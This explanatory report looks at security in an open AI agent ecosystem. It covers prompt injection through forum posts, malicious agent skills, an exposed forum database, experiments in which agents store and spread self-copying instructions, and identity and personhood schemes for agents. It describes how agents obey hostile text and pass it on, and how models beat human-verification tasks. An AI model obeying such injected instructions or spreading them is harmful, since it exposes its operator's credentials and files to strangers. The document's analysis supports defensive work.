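A forged score can lead the developer's agent to a bad garage, but only when the agent is choosing a service. On a forum, just reading a post can harm the agent.

An agent can attack others by publishing a post that contains an instruction, such as "send me your tax return". Another agent's language model receives the post in the same stream of text as its operator's instructions and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may obey the post as if its operator had written it. This attack is called prompt injection. Willison described it to Fortune (2026) as the most obvious risk of Moltbook.

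The damage depends on what the agent can reach. The developer's agent can read her mail and runs on a computer that may also hold her passwords and files. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel says in another Fortune article that "these systems are operating as 'you'". By default, OpenClaw lets the model decide whether to authorise each action, according to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The agent can also edit the files that shape its behaviour, so one bad post could affect everything it does afterwards.

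### From a post to an effect

Suppose a stranger publishes a post on Moltbook that is meant to make agents send him saved passwords. It harms the developer only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Moltbook accepts the post and leaves it up.
2. Her agent fetches it.
3. The model treats the text as an instruction and complies.
4. The agent can reach the passwords and send them out.
5. Nothing outside the model stops it, such as a request for her approval or a sandbox (an isolated environment that separates the agent from the rest of the computer).

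The expected number of victims is the number of readers multiplied by the share that gets past each later condition. If 1,000 agents read the post, 5% comply, half of those can reach passwords and 80% of those have no outside control, the result is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20

These shares are invented, but they show why a model that refuses 95% of the time may not be safe enough, because the stranger loses nothing by trying the 980 agents that don't give him anything.

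An operator needs to remove only one condition to prevent this. For example, the developer could run a second agent for the forum, on a separate machine with no access to her mail or passwords. A hostile post could still make that agent write nonsense, but the agent would have no passwords to send.

### Posts by other members

The security company Zenity tested part of this sequence on the live forum. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes posts that, in less than a week, led more than 1,000 distinct endpoints in over 70 countries to contact a site Zenity controlled. The Decoder reports more than 1,600 visits. Another Zenity page gives lower figures of 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests, perhaps from an earlier count.

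Zenity's experiment shows that a stranger's post can cause activity on machines outside the forum. A link in a post can also lead to a page with further instructions. Zenity deliberately stopped at a harmless web request, and agents open links in ordinary work, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have given up a password. It also gives no compliance rate, because the number of agents that read the posts is missing. For scale, 1,000 is less than 1% of the roughly 124,000 agents that were active in Moltbook's busiest week.

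Real attackers were active too. *When Agents Talk* attributes 1,884 posts on 31 January to two accounts, probably run by the same operator. The accounts disguised requests for votes and follows as system commands, but the study doesn't report how many agents obeyed. A researcher from Tenable, another security company, joined the forum posing as a bot and saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk. But a stolen password would not normally show up in a public thread, so this is only weak evidence that agents were safe.

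### Skills that carry malware

Evidence of working attacks is stronger for OpenClaw skills, which can contain programs as well as instructions for the model. An agent installs a skill in order to follow it, which largely satisfies the third condition. If the skill includes a harmful program, the attack may work without fooling the model.

Most skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 469,664 links to ClawHub in Moltbook posts and comments, 48% of all links on the forum. The pattern suggests automated comment spam, but they did not check how many of the links led to harmful skills.

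The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, came to light on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, and that one account had published 677 of them. The skills installed programs that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys for language models. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. To publish a skill, they needed only a text file and an account more than a week old.

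A limit on uploads would have slowed the attackers. At five new skills per account per week, they would have needed 237 accounts to publish 1,184 skills in a week. Few honest developers would have noticed the limit.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely:

- The security firm Koi found 341 among 2,857 ClawHub skills (12%) in an early audit, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), and later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew.
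- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills (0.16%).
- *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 among the 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April (0.9%).

These figures don't form a trend, because the studies used different collections and different standards of proof. The last study manually reviewed only the 2,473 skills its software had flagged, so it may have missed others. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same skill under new names and authors, and counted each copy separately, so its count includes duplicates.

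Most of the malware was conventional. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. People could fall for this as easily as agents. Fortune describes one fake skill that reached ClawHub's front page and tricked users into pasting a command that downloaded harmful scripts.

None of these counts measures how many computers the skills infected. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills confirmed in April were still identifiable in ClawHub's registry. But deleting a registry entry doesn't remove a skill from the computers that already have it or recover a stolen password.

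### The platform as a single point of control

Operators set up their agents to fetch an instruction file at each heartbeat and follow it, so whoever controls that file can direct the agents without deceiving the model.

Tampering is more dangerous when agents visit more often. If agents check in at random times and a hostile version of the file stays up for ten minutes, about 4% of them would fetch it with a visit every four hours (10/240), compared with a third with a visit every 30 minutes. Moltbook's switch to more frequent visits in February therefore gave its staff less time to catch a bad file.

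No source documents tampering with the file, but an incident on 31 January 2026 showed how poorly Moltbook had protected its posts, which agents also read. Gal Nagli of Wiz looked at the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor's browser and found a key to the forum's database. Such a key can safely be public if the database has rules about who may read or change each record. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone with the key had full access. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly independently found the same flaw.

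The database exposed:

- about 1.5 million API keys
- the secret codes for claiming agents
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI keys
- the forum's posts, which anyone could edit.

<br>

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC, and Moltbook had closed every security hole by 01:00. The first fix, at 23:29, protected the API keys. Posts stayed editable until 00:44 because Wiz only discovered that problem at 00:31. The database may have been open since the launch, up to five days earlier.

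Wiz considers the write access more dangerous than the leak. Moltbook made the stolen API keys useless by resetting them within days, although the owners of OpenAI keys in private messages had to cancel those themselves. With write access, an intruder without an account could have put hostile instructions into a popular post that agents were already reading, under the original author's name and without meeting a rate limit. Agents could have acted on the change before anybody noticed it.

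The two problems overlapped, since anyone with a stolen key could also publish new posts as a well-known agent. Unlike edited posts, though, these would start without readers.

Nagli tested the write access by replacing one live post with a harmless notice. Wiz reports no malicious edits by others, but it says the flaw casts doubt on posts, votes and karma from the period. That period includes the first days of most research datasets on Moltbook.

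Operators could reduce their dependence on the platform by storing a hash of the instruction file and approving each new version before their agents follow it. Moltbook made six notable changes in its first five weeks, so operators would have had to approve roughly one version a week. These checks would not protect an agent from edited posts.

### How much of the content was harmful

Two large studies sorted Moltbook's content into similar categories but got different results.

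| Label | Zerhoudi and colleagues (2,494,810 posts and comments) | *When Agents Talk* (228,684 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative, such as threats or demands for obedience | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious, such as scams and theft of credentials | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Total flagged | 27.6% | 18.3% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled and a language model had checked. They converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and found 20 typical points for each label. They then gave every other post or comment the label of the nearest point. This method needs little enough computation to label millions of items, but it measures resemblance rather than intent, so it can give a warning about a scam the same label as the scam itself.

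The study gives no accuracy figure for the automatic labels, which seem to have depended heavily on a post's subject. The method labelled 48% of items about economics malicious, compared with 0.06% of items about identity, and labelled only 0.2% of political items safe. Also, 84% of the items were comments, but the labelled examples were all posts. The 27.6% is therefore a rough estimate of how much content resembled harmful posts.

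*When Agents Talk*, published in June 2026 by the security company 10a Labs, covers posts by about 39,500 accounts from 28 January to 13 February. A language model first filtered out benign posts, then sorted the rest into the three categories. Experts checked about 400 posts and disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, which the study says it may have overcounted. A security specialist also reviewed the posts flagged as malicious, so the 1.5% has better support than the other figures. However, the second-largest group of those posts predicted that civilisation would collapse, which hardly fits the study's definition of technical exploitation or scams.

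A few accounts wrote much of the material flagged as harmful. Two accounts wrote 7,179 of the posts flagged in *When Agents Talk*, about 17% of them. Without those two accounts, the flagged share of all posts would fall from 18.3% to 15.6%. In the Passau data, ten accounts wrote 20.5% of the flagged items. Five of the ten had almost the same share of flagged content (about 64% to 65%) and repeated themselves to almost the same degree, which suggests a common operator but doesn't prove one.

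One group of cryptocurrency scams looked different because it had about one post per account. It made up 3.32% of the 3,378 malicious posts, or about 112 posts, written by 112 accounts. One would expect this pattern if a single operator had spread the same scam across many accounts, but many separate scammers could also produce it.

Studies with narrower definitions found less. The Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found hidden instructions in 506 posts, or 2.6% of its sample, according to Frank on Fraud's *AI Agents Built Social Network*. Zerhoudi and colleagues put that sample at 19,802 posts. They also cite a study of 39,026 posts in which about 18% contained language urging readers to act. Much of that may be ordinary advice between agents, so a filter can't simply block every post that gives instructions.

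#### Leaked credentials and attack talk

Zerhoudi and colleagues also searched their whole collection for text that looked like credentials. They found four different GitHub tokens, three Amazon cloud keys, four keys for the payment company Stripe and 159 possible credit card numbers, but could not confirm that any were valid. Some were several days old when the researchers tested them, so their owners may have cancelled them. Others may never have been real. The researchers also found 55 possible passwords, but could not determine whether they worked, and 1,237 distinct email addresses, which are not credentials but can expose people to spam or fraud.

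To study talk of attacks, the researchers selected 587 entries with a keyword filter, so the count doesn't measure how common such talk was. Software grouped 206 of them by subject, and 122 of those discussed how to design teams of agents for security attacks, including how one agent could check another's work. Other posts showed attempts to guess passwords. In one group, at least 15 hostile posts repeated the same command, but it failed every time because the author had left out required settings, so the attack never ran.

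### Whether an attack can pass from agent to agent

Controlled experiments measured whether agents obeyed what they read, which neither of the large content studies did. The experiments also tested whether an agent that obeyed would pass the instruction on.

Zhang and colleagues ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. In each trial, an infected agent tried to make another agent store a self-copying instruction in its configuration file. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent stored the instruction, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. Across 2,250 trials with five language models, 63% succeeded. The success rate was 82% when the instruction came in a skill, 55% in a direct message and 51% on a web page. It ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the model.

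The test favoured the attacker in several ways. The researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% apparently leaves out agents that would have declined to install one. The infected agent also had up to three attempts of eight turns each, and first attempts succeeded only about 46% of the time, averaged over the models. On Moltbook, 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads, so there was little opportunity to persuade them over many turns. The researchers expect slower spread in real use.

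*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas and instructions that spread because agents choose to repeat them. A language model wrote candidate texts, and the researchers kept and revised the ones that spread best. They then tested the texts in a chain of meetings. At each meeting, two agents exchanged messages, then the software erased the conversation and kept only the agents' files. Newly infected agents went on to meet others.

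If an infected agent converts a share *p* of the agents it meets, the infection grows only if

number of agents met × p > 1

Agents that had stored the text in the file they load at every start infected 55% of the next agents. Those that had stored it elsewhere infected 17%. Since 88% of infected agents were of the first kind, the average was

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

so each agent had to meet more than two others for the infection to grow.

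The same approach failed on a replica of Moltbook. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the hostile text. The researchers got moderate spread on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, only after adding an installation script that overwrote the agent's file. That version relied partly on conventional malware, like most of the malicious skills on ClawHub.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched the real forum's posts up to 18 March. They used keywords and a language model to narrow about 700,000 posts to roughly 2,000 apparent attempts at self-spreading, by about 400 authors. In one campaign, posts asked readers to write in a community called m/askmoltys and to copy the invitation into all their future posts. Some agents did so, but the instruction did not spread from them to a second group. Seven synchronised bots wrote most of the posts, and the copying ended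 soon after the bots stopped posting.

A campaign for a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism, continued briefly after its main author slowed down, though human operators may have helped sustain it. The researchers found no successful agent-to-agent epidemic on Moltbook in the forum's busiest weeks, but they call their search rough, and it could have missed subtler attempts.

#### What stopped the spread in tests

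The two experiments produced different results for written warnings. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph that described self-spreading instructions and told the agent not to comply. This made agents almost immune, and more than 150 texts designed to overcome the warning failed to spread beyond one agent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the strongest written rules only reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37%.

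The results probably differ because the tests did. The 150 texts all targeted one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the warning named the exact behaviour the texts depended on. Zhang and colleagues used four other models and included skills. In their failed cases, the protective rule and the hostile instruction were often in the same file, and the model followed the more specific of the two. A warning takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but an operator shouldn't rely on it alone.

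A sandbox stopped every attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because it discarded the altered files at the end of each session. Blocking dangerous commands prevented the harmful action, but agents still passed the instruction on in 70% of trials. The researchers also examined configuration files published on GitHub, and none of the 50 that came from users' backups or active installations had the sandbox switched on. People who publish such files may not be typical, but the result suggests that many agents run without a sandbox.

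### What low entry cost makes worse

Exploiting the exposed database required no account, a hostile post requires one, and ClawHavoc used twelve. Even fairly expensive registration would not have prevented these attacks, because a thief who expects to empty a cryptocurrency wallet can afford twelve accounts.

Easy entry mainly helps attackers repeat an attack, for instance by publishing enough copies of a post to reach more readers. In the earlier example, a post with 1,000 readers had 20 victims. If more accounts bring it 10,000 readers and nothing else changes, it will have 200 victims.

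| Harm | What cheap entry adds | Could it happen on a closed platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | More copies, more votes and a quick return after a ban | Yes, through a compromised member or text from outside |
| Malicious skills | New publisher accounts after each removal | Yes, if members install outside software |
| A hostile instruction file | Almost nothing | Yes, if agents obey a central file |
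| An exposed database | More accounts to expose | Yes |
| Spread between agents | More strangers to reach | Yes |

Papadopoulos and colleagues set up a closed team of six agents that shared a programming project, gave one agent a hostile ideology and let it message the others. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash often adopted the ideology, and some dropped their assigned work, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it.

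A closed platform may even be more vulnerable in one respect, because an agent that believes it is hearing from a colleague may be less careful. In the chain experiment, agents became more suspicious when told they were on a social network, and infection rates fell substantially. But a company that runs all its own agents can sandbox every one of them, whereas Moltbook can't control how its members set up their computers.

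## Tying agents to accountable people

Suppose the garage releases ten inspection slots each morning, and one day ten agents book all ten within a second. They may act for ten car owners, or for one reseller who hopes to sell the slots on. The garage might decide to accept only "verified agents", but that phrase can refer to any of four facts:

- which key signed the request
- which domain or organisation stands behind the key
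- which human answers for what the agent does
- whether the garage has already counted that human under another name.

Ten bookings at a garage could carry valid signatures from ten real domains and still all come from one reseller. An anonymous credential could show that ten different people sent them, but the garage wouldn't know whom to bill for a missed appointment. On Moltbook, a person claims an agent by posting on X, which gives only weak evidence of who they are or how many agents they have.

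### Signed web requests

Websites often recognise an automated visitor by its network address or by the name it gives itself. Anyone can copy the name, and addresses change hands. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a signature instead. Their text is a working-group draft at the IETF, dated 1 September, and not yet a standard. Under the draft, the developer's booking would go like this:

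1. She creates a pair of matching keys. The private one stays with her agent, and she publishes the other at a reserved path on her own domain, say devagent.example.
2. Her agent writes its request to the garage and adds three headers. One gives her domain, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one contains the signature.
3. The garage's server fetches the key file from her domain, unless it already has a copy, and picks the key that the request names.
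4. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are in order, it applies whatever rule the garage has set for devagent.example.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published on that domain signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it may book on anyone's behalf.

The signature need cover only the garage's host name and the location of the keys, so anyone who saw the request could attach the signature to a different request to the same garage until the signature expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. When the agent puts the slot it wants in the body of the request, the signature protects that choice only if the agent also adds and signs a hash of the body.

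The developer also cannot immediately revoke a stolen key. She can delete it from her file, but sites will still accept it until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day with the setting in the draft's example.

Signatures don't limit the number of agents either. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its address for a new one, and they intend the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The reseller doesn't need ten domains, because the owner of one domain can create subdomains for free and publish a key file on each. The garage could set one allowance for each domain and all its subdomains, but then all the customers of a hosting company that gives each of them a subdomain would share that allowance.

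Companies already sign requests this way. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) names Vercel, Shopify and Visa among those that had implemented an earlier version. At the time, Amazon's AgentCore Browser, which lets many customers' agents use websites, had one key for the whole service, so a site could recognise the service but couldn't tell its customers apart. Amazon planned to move to a key for each customer.

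### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds a registration authority and a public log. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), the garage asks the authority to register version 2.1.0 of its booking agent at api.hillgarage.example. The authority checks that the garage controls the domain, using an automated test that many websites already pass to get their certificates. It then obtains one ordinary certificate for the domain and another that names the exact version, and records the registration in a log that can only be added to. The garage then adds DNS records that point to the log entry and contain the fingerprint of its ordinary certificate.

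When the developer's agent books, it can check as much of this as the job warrants. At the draft's Bronze level, it checks only the domain's certificate, as a browser does. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with the fingerprint in DNS, and at Gold, it also looks up the log entry. If her agent has its own registration, it can present its version certificate in return, so the garage learns its domain and version.

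The draft opens with the example of a payment agent that must decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, when an impostor may be using a similar domain. ANS only partly solves this, because the fraudster at hill-garage.example controls that domain and so can register it and pass a Gold check. A Legal Entity Identifier, an official code for organisations, could distinguish the two garages, but it is optional, and the developer's agent would need to know the correct code.

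The version number is also a declaration. The draft requires a new registration for every software change, but the log can't show which software is running. The draft lists proof of that as future work.

The April draft was due to expire on 15 October. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard, with statements of support from GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Salesforce and others. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents* (Agent Name Service), still describes the specifications as drafts but offers a working reference implementation. GoDaddy already runs a public agent search, *Discover Verified*, which shows each agent's verification status.

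### From a domain to a person

Neither system has to name a human. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that people need a way to explicitly delegate authority to an agent and control what it may do. The developer might sign a statement authorizing her agent to book car repairs for up to $200 until 31 December, and the garage could check her signature before accepting the booking.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes time-limited delegation of this kind, in which people identify themselves with logins they already have. It also assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. An ordinary login doesn't show that its owner has no others, so ten delegations from ten logins could still lead back to one reseller.

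Proof of personhood addresses the counting problem by having an issuer give each human at most one root credential, on which all of that person's agents depend. The best-known attempt is World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, which usually enrols people with an iris scan. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes World's toolkit for delegating the resulting World ID to an agent.

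With such a credential, the developer's agent asks the garage for a slot, and the garage's server requests proof that a human is behind the agent. According to Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, the agent responds with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a unique, enrolled person authorised the agent but does not reveal who that person is.

The usual design for counting people without names adds a code derived from the person's secret and the site's name. All the developer's agents would produce the same code at the garage, but they would share a different code at another site. If the garage allows one slot per code, her second agent gets no slot, and neither do the reseller's other nine. According to MEXC's *World Unveils AgentKit for Human-Verified AI Agents with Coinbase Integration* (2026), one person may link many agents to a World ID, and platforms can apparently tell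 that the same person is behind them.

The company behind World compares the arrangement to a "power of attorney". Like a power of attorney, it lets a person authorize an agent to act for them, but it doesn't provide the same accountability because the garage never learns who that person is.

| Technique | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | The key, and the domain that publishes it | The human, and how many domains they use | In use; the standard is a draft |
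| Agent Name Service | The domain and the declared version; the organisation only if it adds an identifier | The human, and how many domains they use | Draft, with working software and a public search |
| Signed delegation | The human, if someone has checked their identity | Whether they have other identities | Mostly proposals |
| Anonymous proof of personhood | That the issuer has counted this human once | Who the human is | World's toolkit launched as a beta in March |

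### One allowance per person

*AgentID Protocol* (2026) points out that without a stable identity, sites fall back on rate limits per network address, and agents can easily change addresses. Limits per key are no better, because each extra key raises the total allowance. If the platform knows that one person runs all the agents, it can make them share a single token bucket. At Moltbook's rate of 100 requests a minute per agent, this would cut the total limit for an operator with 88 agents from 8,800 to 100.

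That would be too strict for a company with 50 honest agents. The platform could sell it a larger allowance or grant one after a review, since the company has no reason to hide that the agents are its own. But one person can set up several companies, so a limit of one credential per human works only if every company's agents also trace back to a human, or if the platform checks companies separately.

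Binding agents to people also depends on the server enforcing its limits. It would have done little on 5 February, when Moltbook let four accounts exceed even their individual limits.

Reviews can work the same way. Suppose an agent has ten honest reviews that average 60, and its owner adds 80 perfect scores from 80 wallets. The plain average rises to

(10 × 60 + 80 × 100) / 90 ≈ 95.6

If the registry can see that one person controls the 80 wallets and counts them as one reviewer, the average is

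(10 × 60 + 1 × 100) / 11 ≈ 63.6

If the platform can also identify the reviewer as the agent's owner, it can drop the review. The owner could still ask friends to write reviews, but would need a different friend for each one.

### The controls an Australian framework calls foundational

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, analyse what organisations can do when their agents deal with other people's. The Gradient Institute wrote this framework for the Australian government and published it in August. It separates systems in which one organisation runs every agent, groups of organisations with agreed rules, and open environments where agents meet strangers. It calls a control foundational if it provides infrastructure that other controls depend on, much as a ban depends on knowing whom to ban. For open environments, these controls are:

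- proof of personhood, with at most one root credential per human
- principal binding, which ties each agent to a human and lets others see when several agents have the same one
- markers in web requests, such as the signatures that Meunier and Major describe
- voluntary identity standards, under which an organisation gives its agents credentials that others can check
- public services through which others can find and check those credentials.

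The basic controls for groups with agreed rules include a shared identity system, a tamper-evident log, a shared test environment and records that each participant signs. A signed record commits the signer to that account of events, but it doesn't prove that an action happened.

The framework makes these optional, and many of them aren't available yet on the open internet. The technical standards for credentials are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but they have no incentive to do so for an agent on a home computer, like the developer's. Revocation is also unsolved, because an issuer can't reliably reach everyone who might check a cancelled credential. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which works poorly for long-running agents.

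Reid and colleagues model an issuer on Let's Encrypt, the free, automated service that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because a computer can check that an applicant controls a domain in seconds, whereas an issuer needs documents, biometrics or other people's word to confirm that a person hasn't enrolled before.

Payment systems are further along in tying agents to accountable people. The framework reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets merchants see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. The bank already knows who the cardholder is, so someone can be held responsible for the bill. But one person can hold several cards, so a merchant can't tell from a card whether it has already counted the owner under another one.

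### Fresh human effort in each period

After passing a one-time check, an operator can run an account by machine indefinitely. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes requiring every account to solve a short task in each period to stay active. This is a version of the same group's delay-function scheme that uses human effort instead of processor time. Example tasks include matching a distorted picture, reading a random phrase aloud and following a moving target.

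The proof that cost grows with the number of accounts rests on four assumptions:

- Humans usually solve the task before its deadline of a few seconds, and machines rarely do.
- Each answer counts for only one account and one period.
- Late answers don't count.
- One human can solve at most τ tasks per period.

If an attacker has *m* people, they can solve at most *m* × τ tasks, and each task keeps one account active. For *s* accounts, the attacker therefore needs

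m ≥ s / τ

people in every period. Hired workers don't break this result, because the attacker has to pay for their time again in the next period.

The cost depends on τ, which can be large. A worker who needs 15 seconds per task can solve 240 an hour if the tasks don't all arrive at once. At an illustrative wage of $3 an hour, each task costs 1.25 cents, so an account with one task a day costs 37.5 cents a month. A million accounts would cost $375,000 a month, compared with roughly $28,000 under the delay function. The developer would spend 15 seconds a day on her agent, and a company with 50 agents would spend 12.5 minutes. Hourly tasks would cost an attacker 24 times as much, but the developer would have to get up at night to keep her agent active.

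The proof also treats the contribution of machines as negligible, but in the paper's own test, AI models solved 18% of the short reasoning tasks, compared with 85% for thirty people. An attacker with 100,000 accounts could therefore keep about 18,000 active in each period without hiring anybody. If each account got only one attempt, honest people would be shut out 15% of the time. With two independent attempts, 98% of people would pass, but so would 33% of machine-run accounts.

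The assumption that machines rarely succeed looks even weaker in late 2026. The paper dates from January and tested unnamed public models through their standard interfaces. The models took 18.4 seconds on average to match pictures, compared with 6.2 seconds for humans, and slowness alone explained a significant share of their failures. In Xu and Li's later test, language models typically answered questions about a written report in about six seconds or less. The task was different, but the result suggests that models are no longer too slow to solve short reasoning puzzles. Reid and colleagues wrote in August that capable agents increasingly defeat CAPTCHA-style checks.

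Machines scored about zero on tasks involving speech and moving targets. These scores may reflect the test more than the models' abilities, since the interfaces might not have let them speak or move a pointer. Speech software can read a random phrase aloud, so the speech task works only if synthetic voices can be detected. Maleki and colleagues expect some tasks to fail and suggest rotating them. Their argument requires only one suitable kind of task in each period, but a platform that adopted the scheme today couldn't safely assume that it had one.

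### Objections and replies

People can sell or rent their credentials. A student who never uses a forum, for example, might rent out her place on it. Binding doesn't prevent this, but it forces an attacker to find a real person for every allowance. At an illustrative rent of $5 a month, 1,000 credentials would cost $5,000 a month, while 1,000 unclaimed Moltbook accounts cost practically nothing. That would stop a spammer who expects to earn a tenth of a cent from each account, but the ClawHavoc attackers, who published malicious skills from twelve accounts, would have paid only $60 a month. The risk of a permanent ban gives people a reason not to rent out their credentials if they expect to need them later.

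Loss of anonymity is a more serious drawback. Someone may run one agent under her own name and another in a support group for an illness, and not want anybody to connect them. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can let others track that person, and they prefer keys that represent a role or a company. Site-specific codes work well when a platform only needs to count people, but not when it needs to know whom to hold responsible, because somebody must then be able to recover the name. Even without names, a site can see which of its agents share an owner. It could use a separate code for each community, but an operator would then get a separate allowance in each.

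Any check also excludes people who can't complete it. Linking an agent to World requires a verified World ID, the World App and a supported agent, according to Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans*. People without a suitable phone can't do this, and others may not have access to an iris scan or may not want one. Document checks exclude people without identity papers. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks don't suit people with visual, hearing or motor impairments.

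A platform can accept several kinds of proof, but if three issuers don't compare their records, one person can collect three credentials and get an allowance for each. That is still far better than one person having a thousand allowances. The platform could also admit unverified agents and make them all share one small allowance. A developer could then register her agent without an iris scan, though spammers could use up the shared allowance before her agent ran.

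Whoever issues the credentials gains power over everyone who needs them. An issuer could raise its prices, refuse a critic or issue credentials for people who don't exist. Courtney and colleagues recognise a related risk in ANS, where one company may run both the registration authority and the log, and an intruder who took over that company could forge entries. They propose copying a fingerprint of the log to an independent public ledger and having different companies run the authority and the log. These measures would help expose later changes to the log, but they can't show whether a new personhood credential belongs to a real human, so competing issuers and outside audits would still matter.

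An identified operator can still run a harmful agent. In the words of the Agent Name Service site, "Applications still decide what a peer may do." Binding an agent to a person helps mainly after the harm, because the platform can ban the person instead of one account, and the person can't easily return under a new name. But if a hostile post takes over the developer's agent, its next message will carry her valid signature and a valid proof that a unique human authorised it. A permanent ban would then punish a victim of the attack. The platform could instead suspend the agent and ask her to repair it, but it can reach her only if the binding includes a way to contact her.

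## Who sets and enforces the rules

Suppose the developer's agent pays $180 in advance for a car inspection, but when she arrives at the address, there is no garage. The seller was another agent, with an account on Moltbook and an entry in the MCP registry. She wants her money back and wants someone to remove the seller before it cheats anyone else.

### Who owes what after a fraud

The man who runs the fraudulent agent owes her $180. He took money for a service he never meant to provide, which is fraud whether he typed the messages himself or had a language model write them.

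Since March, Moltbook's terms have also made users liable for what their agents do. According to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, the five short rules they replaced made agents responsible for their own posts and asked humans only to monitor and manage the agents. Under those rules, a victim could not have recovered damages from the responsible party, because an agent has no money and cannot be sued.

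The new terms may still do little for her. Each user accepts responsibility in a contract with Moltbook, so the promise mainly protects Moltbook, and another user might not be able to enforce it. The promise also works only if Moltbook knows who made it. If the fraudulent agent is one of the many that nobody ever claimed, there may be no identifiable person to hold responsible.

Responsibility is less clear if the seller is honest but someone used a hostile post to take over his agent, which then sold fake inspections and sent the money to a stranger. The seller didn't commit fraud, because fraud requires intent. A court might find him careless, for example because he ran the agent without a sandbox, but few people use one. Whoever wrote the post is to blame and is also the hardest person to find. Reid and colleagues also see a gap in responsibility when many individually reasonable actions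 add up to a harm and no single contributor was decisive. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to work out how existing law applies.

The other parties can mostly limit further damage:

- Moltbook can suspend the account and give the police the email address and X account behind it, if it has them.
- The registry can mark the entry as deleted.
- The model's developer can close the seller's account if he rents the model as a service. If he downloaded the model and runs it at home, the developer can't switch it off.
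- The police can demand records and prosecute, though they may not pursue a $180 loss across a border. A thousand such losses would be a stronger case, but somebody would first have to connect them.

None of them holds the $180. Whether she gets it back may depend mostly on how her agent paid, since a card company can often reverse a payment, while a stablecoin transfer is normally final.

### What a registry will remove

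The MCP Registry's moderation policy lists four grounds for removal: illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. The fake garage doesn't clearly fit any of them. A server that only returned marketing copy would count as spam, but this one works, takes bookings and contains no malware. The maintainers could treat it as illegal content, though the policy's examples are obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools.

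The MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) are broader. They forbid entries meant to mislead, including ones that falsely imply a link to another business, so they would cover a seller who imitated the real Hill Garage. They also disclaim all responsibility for the listed servers. Under the moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

Under the MCP Registry's instructions, the developer would report the seller by opening an issue on the registry's GitHub page with a title beginning "Abuse report:". If the server is a downloadable program, she should also report it to the site that hosts the software. The maintainers evidently don't check for broken servers systematically, since many of the active entries that Afsar tried failed to start properly. Some of those may be allowed to stay under the policy's exception for buggy servers.

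The rules for the proposed .agent domain are narrower still. Open Agent Registry is applying to run .agent as a web address ending, like .com. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has not yet added it, and nobody has registered a name there. Open Agent Registry's *agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026) covers phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. Under the policy, the registry would not judge the content of anyone's service.

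If the fraudster registered hill-garage.agent and wrote to the garage's customers, the registry would probably call it phishing. If he traded under a name of his own and never inspected a car, none of the five categories would fit. The policy also leaves open how to classify a page with hidden text that makes visiting agents hand over passwords. Such a page resembles phishing, but it deceives a program rather than a person, and it contains no malicious code.

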